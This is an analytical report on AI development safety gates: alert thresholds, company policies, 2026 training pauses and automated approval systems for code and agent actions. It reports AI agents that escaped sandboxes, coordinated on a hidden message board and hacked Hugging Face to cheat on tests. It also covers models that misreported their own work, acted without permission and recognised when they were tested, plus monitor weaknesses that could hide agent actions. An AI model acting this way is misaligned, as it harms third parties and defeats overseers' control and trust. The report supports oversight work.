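The developer should act when a model reaches an alert level set below the score at which it would be dangerous. The alert level is the dangerous score minus both the points the model gains between tests and the amount by which testers may underestimate it. Suppose a model would be dangerous at 60% on a set of hacking tasks and gains 2 points a week. If the developer tests it every four weeks and might underestimate it by 5 points, the alert level is 60 − 8 − 5, or 47%. If progress doubled to 4 points a week, the developer would have to test every two weeks or lower the alert level to 39%, which would also stop more harmless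 models.

Some company rules have measured the interval between assessments in compute instead of weeks. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one. In a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could test the model at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and not again until the end, after using the remaining three quarters of the compute.

If the scores stay low, work continues. If they reach the alert level, the developer studies the model more closely or applies the safeguards for the next level, such as misuse filters and better protection against theft. Results are often unclear, and a cautious developer then treats the threshold as crossed. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

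The developer then writes up the evidence. A risk report lists the dangers and rates them. In a safety case, the developer must go further and argue from the evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not try. Inability is by far the easiest to show, but developers can no longer use that argument once their models become capable of serious harm.

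Finally, a named person or committee decides whether the model can be trained further or released. The rules should specify who may override a failed check, and the company should record the reason for each override. Otherwise nobody can later tell an authorised exception from a violation.

### What three companies have promised

The table compares the published rules of three developers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, so parts of the OpenAI column may soon be out of date.

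| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 |
| How the gate works | The company publishes risk reports and a plan for improving safety | "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models need them during development too | "Critical Capability Levels", with earlier alert levels; a safety case before release |
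| Who decides | The company's leaders | The company's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Google's internal governance bodies |
| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic does not promise to stop unless it has a significant lead | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but must say so publicly and check that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Google DeepMind may make its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

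All three companies allow themselves to loosen their rules if a competitor is less careful. They reason that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, withholding it prevents little further harm. That is sometimes true, but each company could cite another's behaviour as an excuse, so a single careless developer might lead them all to loosen their rules.

Under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not provide adequate safeguards, although that policy too allowed lower standards if a competitor was already creating serious risk. Anthropic's commitments under the new version are weakest when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to rush. The leading American companies are so close together that the condition may seldom apply.

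### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that set off most of the 2026 pauses involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares the model's size to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to find out how dangerous its models were. Many copies of the model worked separately, each in a sandbox (a closed-off virtual computer) that was supposed to have no internet access.

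The sandboxes could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. Agents had been misusing it since the spring. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not realise how much it mattered. After the service crashed on 4 July, they closed some security holes and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

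On 10 July an agent shared 14 working passwords or keys that their owners had left exposed online. These were for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days, agents used stolen access and previously unknown software flaws to take control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and eight days after the agents started running code at Hugging Face.

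The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Most agents already had the right answer, but they had read online that the scoring software would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

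Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation.

The harm came from a test meant to inform release decisions, so a gate before release would not have prevented it. To see what the model could do, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its customers get and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during these exercises. There had been other warnings, such as a new model OpenAI described in July that often kept looking for a way out of its sandbox when earlier models would have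 stopped and gone back to the user.

OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitors' compute use at about 20% of the compute being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, the company could therefore do about 17% less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. Although this is fast for people, it is slow relative to agents that give each other six-minute deadlines. OpenAI eventually wants the system to stop the activity automatically in severe cases.

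### Pauses and cancelled releases

OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions to stop or delay work between August and November.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical cyber level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks for the models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August, pending more evidence of alignment |
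| Anthropic's August pause | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Training of unreleased models in riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Attempts to break the company's own defences | 11 days, until OpenAI had made repairs and improved monitoring and shutdown |
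| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Public release | Plans to train further from the same base model | Permanent for that version |
| Anthropic's November delay | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and service to customers | At least six weeks; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied in January |

OpenAI began to slow down before the August pause. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed these runs one by one, giving priority to safety research. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its August posts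 did not include how much evidence of alignment it would need to restart the largest run.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and began a limited release two days later. Reaching this threshold, OpenAI's highest, triggers stronger safeguards rather than a ban, and OpenAI can release the model once its leaders consider those safeguards sufficient. This is defensible if the safeguards work, but the name "Critical" could wrongly suggest that the model is too dangerous to release.

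After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models during cybersecurity tests, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

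OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They did not find an easy way to do this while evading the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted training on 1 October.

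This is a better gate than a fixed waiting period, because the company tested the repaired defences with the kind of system they had to contain. But the public did not learn of the restart until 23 October, 22 days later. On 22 October, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

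OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Altman called the cancellation a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users.

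He has a point, and it makes the case weaker evidence for safety gates in general. A model that lies to customers about its work is a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to skip the update. It had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it had less need for a new release.

### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of the five because no accident forced it. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights before training the next generation. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had restricted the internal use of one model until it had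 done more testing.

The company has used the delay to work on safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving over 100 more, many from the teams that make models more capable. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The number of fixes gives little idea of how serious the issues were, but moving senior engineers is a real sacrifice.

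Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but it is far less than the year or two he hopes to gain. Anthropic expects its smaller research projects to recover part of the lost time. Meanwhile, customers can use Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

Investors do not seem to have objected to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it became a public company, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise does not support the fear that a short delay will immediately lower a company's share price.

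### Less time for testing

Commercial pressure also affects how long a company spends testing a model before the decision. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

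OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Its 2025 framework uses both automated tests, which can score every new checkpoint quickly, and "deep dives", in which experts examine more closely whether the model has crossed a threshold. The automated tests are essential during training because no expert team could repeat weeks of work on each checkpoint. But they can only measure what somebody thought to include, and an expert may notice something they miss.

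Faster releases make the problem worse. OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra ready within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, several newer versions would come out before experts finished a six-month study of one. Developers could study a family of models built on the same base and give each update a shorter examination, but an update can behave worse than the model it replaces, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

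An earlier OpenAI release was a mistake even though the model had passed every formal test. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in May 2025. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

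OpenAI had the warning but no rule requiring it to take the warning into account. The small trial added to the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and users liked being flattered. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it learned something from this.

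### Whether the gates bind

Companies built all the gates described so far for themselves, and outsiders have trouble telling whether these gates have stopped anything. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and called the next six weeks a pause, when it would have spent them on post-training anyway.

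The announcement alone is not enough to settle that question. Another reader thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to the staff moves as a sacrifice that suggested good faith. These are reasons to believe Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can check them well. To settle it, an auditor would need the training schedule from before the decision and a log of what the chips did afterwards.

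Companies can also be slow to disclose what went wrong. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, and that Google revealed this in September after the Wall Street Journal inquired. An outsider judging Google's safeguards that summer would have lacked the most important evidence.

The tests may mislead the company, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It saw nothing seriously wrong, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could conclude much without substantial further work. A model that recognised tests without saying so would be even harder to judge.

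Developers also set their own standards and can change them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stronger safeguards, so that it no longer covered some insiders with advanced skills. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The change may have been sensible, since defending against one's own experts is very hard, but meeting a standard that the company itself had just narrowed does little to reassure outsiders. OpenAI plans to revise its framework too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says the new measures are part of a general tightening of standards as models improve. Readers will have to compare the old and new versions to check whether every change is stricter.

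Approval gates do seem to constrain companies a little. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, and the company said the cost and delay to its frontier research were great. Anthropic's decision not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public probably cost it a lot of revenue. Nobody has yet shown that a company will hold back a well-behaved, profitable model for long enough to lose its place to a competitor. The evidence so far supports only the claim that these rules can delay work by weeks after a serious incident, and occasionally without one.

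### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes addressing the problem of trust with embedded evaluators, an independent team with the same kind of ongoing access to the company as its employees. The team would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks.

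Anthropic committed to this in September, and evaluators have begun work. In October it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators with this access could probably tell whether the six-week delay was real, because they could read the plans and talk to the people who had changed jobs. They could also catch a change in the pass mark while staff were still discussing it.

An evaluator who can report a problem but cannot stop a training run depends on someone else to act. The company can also limit what the evaluator publishes, as it did when it redacted much of METR's most informative evidence on the speed of the company's research. Some secrecy is legitimate, because details of a security flaw would help attackers. A fair arrangement would let evaluators say publicly when a redaction hides something that would change a reader's conclusion.

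Amodei wants a law to provide the missing authority. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed private bodies would test it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would deal with the competitor clauses within the United States, because every American company would be subject to the same rules.

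A voluntary version may come sooner. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to quietly lower its pass mark, but it would not help much if the three largest developers agreed on a mark they all already met.

### A safety case before training continues

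OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for an earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

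The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, and much of the advice comes from the summer's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, both by hand and with AI agents. They should use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandboxes, then close any gaps. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and a serious alert should call a member of staff and pause the run automatically.

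One recommendation is that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further work. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to conceal what it is doing. This is sensible, but the measurement works only while models still write down that they have noticed a test.

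A safety case also has to show that its layers of protection fail independently. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1 run in 100, the sandbox fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If these failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 200,000. In July they were closely related, because OpenAI was running a persistent model on nearly impossible tasks with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that shared a vulnerable service, and without its usual monitors. Multiplying the three rates would have vastly underestimated the risk of an undetected escape.

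The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI went further on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have roles in the process. These reviews cover the most important gap in July, when a model never meant for customers could do serious damage from inside the research environment.

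OpenAI still judges its own safety case. Aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft even if its manufacturer believes it is safe. An AI developer's safety case will carry as much weight as an aircraft manufacturer's only if someone outside the company can read it in full and refuse permission to train the model further or release it.

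## Automated approval of code changes and agent actions

Leading developers decide a few times a year whether to release a new model, so a committee can spend days on each decision. But a large software company may make tens of thousands of code changes in a day, and a coding agent may ask its user for permission hundreds of times in one session. Companies therefore let software approve most of these changes and actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

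### How an automated gate decides

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that applies fixed rules to clear cases. It blocks actions on a forbidden list, approves those on a low-risk list, and leaves the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For example, a company might always forbid deleting a live customer database and always allow reading a file.

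Many newer gates add a classifier that scores how likely each remaining action is to do harm. The operator sets two thresholds. The gate approves actions that score below the lower threshold, refuses those above the higher one, and holds those in between for a reviewer.

An automated approval gate can err by letting through something harmful (a wrong pass) or stopping something harmless (a wrong block). A wrong block still counts as an error if a reviewer releases the item an hour later. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so only a better classifier can reduce both.

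To choose a threshold, the operator has to weigh possible harm against delay. The gate should stop an action when

$$p \times H > C$$

where p is the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose a delay costs $5 of a programmer's time. If a mistake would cost $50,000, the gate should stop any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. If a mistake would cost only $50, because somebody can restore the file from a backup, the gate should let the action through unless the chance is above 1 in 10. A single threshold for every kind of action would be badly wrong for some of them.

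The rule assumes that stopping an action prevents the harm. A reviewer who notices only one in seven harmful actions prevents only a seventh of the harm, so harm would have to be seven times as likely to justify the delay of asking that reviewer.

### Alarms, queues and thresholds

Like the software that looks for undeclared training runs, even a very accurate approval gate raises mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are usually rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a gate catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. A reviewer who has just released ten harmless actions in a row may not check the next one carefully. Blocking only 0.1% of harmless actions would leave about 20 alarms, half of them real. That would probably help more than raising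 the catch rate from 99% to 100%.

The delay depends on how close the reviewers are to their limit. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time a case spends waiting and under review is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where μ is the number of cases the reviewers can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The formula treats the reviewers as one desk with one queue. If they can handle 10 cases an hour and receive 9, each case takes an hour on average, although the review itself takes only six minutes. If a gate approves half the cases automatically, 4.5 arrive each hour and the average falls to about 11 minutes.

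This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the gate would approve the easy half and leave the harder cases to the reviewers. If those take eight minutes each, the reviewers can handle only 7.5 an hour and the average delay is 20 minutes, still a third of the original.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error and the delay. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 actions in a 40-hour week, 10 of them harmful. The reviewers can again handle 10 cases an hour and are assumed, for simplicity, to make no mistakes.

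| Score that sends an action to review | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions held | Cases per hour | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 0 | 350 | 9 | 60 minutes |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 151 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 0.8 or more | 3 | 33 | 1 | 7 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lets through one harmful action and saves about 333 hours of waiting over the week. Raising it again to 0.8 lets through two more and saves only another 22 hours. If an hour's wait costs $50, the first increase is worthwhile if a harmful action costs less than about $17,000, and the second only if it costs less than about $560. The best threshold therefore depends on how busy the reviewers are as well as how good the classifier is, so a company that hires more reviewers can set a lower threshold.

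### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a gate that can add a change to Meta's software without a person reading it. Meta built it because AI had made code quicker to write, but people still had to check it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and changes submitted by people roughly doubled in length. The share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell.

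RADAR first checks where a change came from, and sets different conditions for each source.

| Source of the change | Main conditions | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes a fixed edit | Meta has approved the script | None |
| A script that uses a language model | Meta has vetted the script's settings | Safest 20% |
| An AI agent following standard instructions | Over 60 days, no incidents and few reversions or rejections; a daily cap | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted instructions |
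| A person | A suitable job and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% |

The risk limit is based on the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely each change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident (a failure in a live service). The score ranks changes against one another, so a limit of 50% admits the safer half. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes would catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be over 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would go unflagged, so Meta does not rely on the score alone.

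A language model then reads the code. It can approve a change only if every part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, correcting comments or adding tests, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If it finds any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a major restructuring, the change goes to a person. Changes made by fixed scripts skip this step because Meta has already checked the scripts.

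A person must always review some code, including open-source code and code that affects Meta's financial reporting. When RADAR approves a bot's change, it waits for a set time so that somebody can still reject the change. An employee's change can pass at two levels. At the lower level, the employee can ship it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, while at the higher level nobody has to review it. Meta's divisions can adjust the limits, and one effectively ignores the risk score for bots' changes and relies on the language model.

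RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, as many as 25,000 in a day, and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. The median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time until a change closed fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that the median for changes reviewed by people was over four times as long.

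Meta also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was about 60%, and reversions and incidents stayed low. Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Why the comparison does not prove cause

RADAR handles changes that Meta has already picked out as safe, and this alone could explain its good record. Suppose the safer half of all changes would cause 2 incidents per million changes and the riskier half would cause 100, whoever reviewed them. A gate that handled only the safer half would have one-fiftieth the incident rate of the riskier half, even if its review prevented no incidents.

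The comparison also does not isolate the changes that no person checked, because its rates cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that RADAR did not itself add to the code. Meta was also changing its rules and models during the rollout. Adams and colleagues leave out details of the statistical model behind their speed estimates. They acknowledge most of these problems.

Experts examined every incident and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, which partly eases the worry about selection. But people who already know about a fault may find it hard to judge whether someone else would have noticed it.

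Meta could get much stronger evidence by sending a random sample of the changes that RADAR would otherwise approve to human reviewers, then comparing how often each group of changes causes incidents. The current evidence supports automatic approval of simple changes in a company with good tests and quick ways to undo mistakes, but it does not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do.

Code review also teaches colleagues about each other's work, and automatic approval removes some of that learning. Adams and colleagues think the loss is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR approves differ from those people usually review, but the loss could grow as RADAR approves more changes.

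### Gates for whole releases

A code change can pass every check and still make the product worse when combined with other changes. Software teams therefore put another gate at the end of the pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release a program.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) presents an automated approval gate built for a marketing assistant that uses several AI agents. Each new version answers a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study. The gate promotes the version if it meets five targets: at least 80% of tasks succeed, 90% of research conversations keep their context, 95% of safety tests pass, 80% of answers that need evidence cite it, and 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds. If the version narrowly misses a target, the gate holds it for a person to examine. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the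 gate rejects the version.

In 38 runs, the gate rejected two versions, both because they cited too little evidence. It would have promoted them without that measure, which is a good argument for testing several qualities separately. But the gate would put a version that passed 67% of its safety tests on hold rather than reject it, because the rejection threshold is 66.5%. That seems far too lenient for a version that fails a third of the tests. The study covers one system, and its developer chose the thresholds from the system's earlier results.

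The number of tests matters as well as the score. A version that passes 96 of 100 safety tests appears to meet a 95% target, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes an approval gate for AI systems in a bank. When the stakes are high enough, the gate requires even the worst plausible rate to meet the threshold, which is set before anyone sees the results. In a pilot on credit memos, 1.6% of the best model's sentences lacked support in the sources, against a limit of 5%.

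Release gates can also check where a component came from. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for models and datasets that a company downloads from others. A signed record would state how a file was made and would be valid only for that exact file. The gate would allow files with good evidence, block dangerous ones and quarantine those with missing evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they accept that scanning a model file cannot reliably find subtle harmful behaviour hidden in its parameters.

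### When an agent should act, ask or refuse

An agent's actions are harder to sort than code changes because the same action can be right for one user and wrong for another. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model (about 4 billion parameters) to choose whether to act, ask the user or refuse.

To get realistic examples, the researchers ran agents on working copies of business software, including team chat, health records and a password manager. They added cases from five public test sets. Two language models labelled each step using 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. An agent should act without asking when it reads a list or makes one limited edit. It should ask when a payment has no amount or two files have the same name. It should refuse to destroy audit records or send internal data to an outsider, even if the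 user wants it to.

On 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry chose correctly whether to act, ask or refuse 91% of the time. It refused 93% of the steps it should have refused. It asked unnecessarily in 5.05% of the steps it should have carried out, and acted without asking in 4.96% of those where it should have asked. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the comparison, chose correctly 73% of the time. It asked unnecessarily at a rate of about 14% and acted without asking at a rate of about 15%. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was the only model trained on examples labelled with these rules.

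A single threshold controls how sure Safety Sentry must be before it acts without asking, and changing it doesn't affect refusals. The most balanced setting was 0.78 for the password manager but only 0.38 for customer-support tickets, as expected, since a leaked password does more harm than a mislabelled ticket. Chen and colleagues chose the overall setting of 0.68 using the test data, which could have made the results look better than they are. The results hardly changed when they chose the setting on separate data instead.

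The balance between the two errors was less stable in other tests. On an email service new to Safety Sentry, accuracy fell to 85%, unnecessary questions rose to 16% and missed questions rose to 8%. Across four combinations of agent software and model, the rate of acting without asking ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%. A company should therefore measure the errors on its own systems before trusting the published figures.

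The test set also contained far more doubtful actions than ordinary work does, since about a third of its steps required asking the user a question. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 ordinary actions require one and the other 9,900 are safe. At the published rates, Safety Sentry would ask about 95 necessary questions and 500 unnecessary ones. With only 16% of the questions necessary, users might soon stop reading them.

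Safety Sentry can reduce unnecessary questions by considering what a user has already approved. In tests where a note about the user's preferences changed the right answer, it chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test, its accuracy fell to 81% when the notes were out of date or contradictory.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approval gate for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit the current project freely, since the user can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or using the internet. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to approve something dangerous.

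The classifier first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the fast check flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the slower check raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

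In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up some work does not authorise an agent to erase that work's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to intervene. A wrong block usually causes only a short delay, so Anthropic can make the classifier stricter than it could if every block stopped the work.

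Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026, after comparing it with manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

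The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because a mistake in the test environment would not have damaged their own projects, although they knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. Even so, the gap is wide enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may prefer manual approval.

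Auto mode does worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% wrong-pass rate for auto mode in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. These cases are much harder than everyday work, so the rate does not contradict Anthropic's, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of cases.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions in place of the user. Most actions run inside a sandbox without review. The second agent reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as editing files outside the sandbox. Sessions stop to wait for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the second agent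 approves about 99% of the actions it reviews.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. In an experiment that planted dangerous commands among the requests, testers rejected about 17% of those commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is much weaker evidence, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

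*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that programmers described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that takes repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, and then asks less often, may therefore be responding to tiredness.

Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the request did not give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a program may show only the program's name, not what it will change.

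Fewer and better requests can therefore help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it explains what the agent intends to do, although people may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Users may pay more useful attention if they approve a plan once and let the agent work within it than if they are asked about every command.

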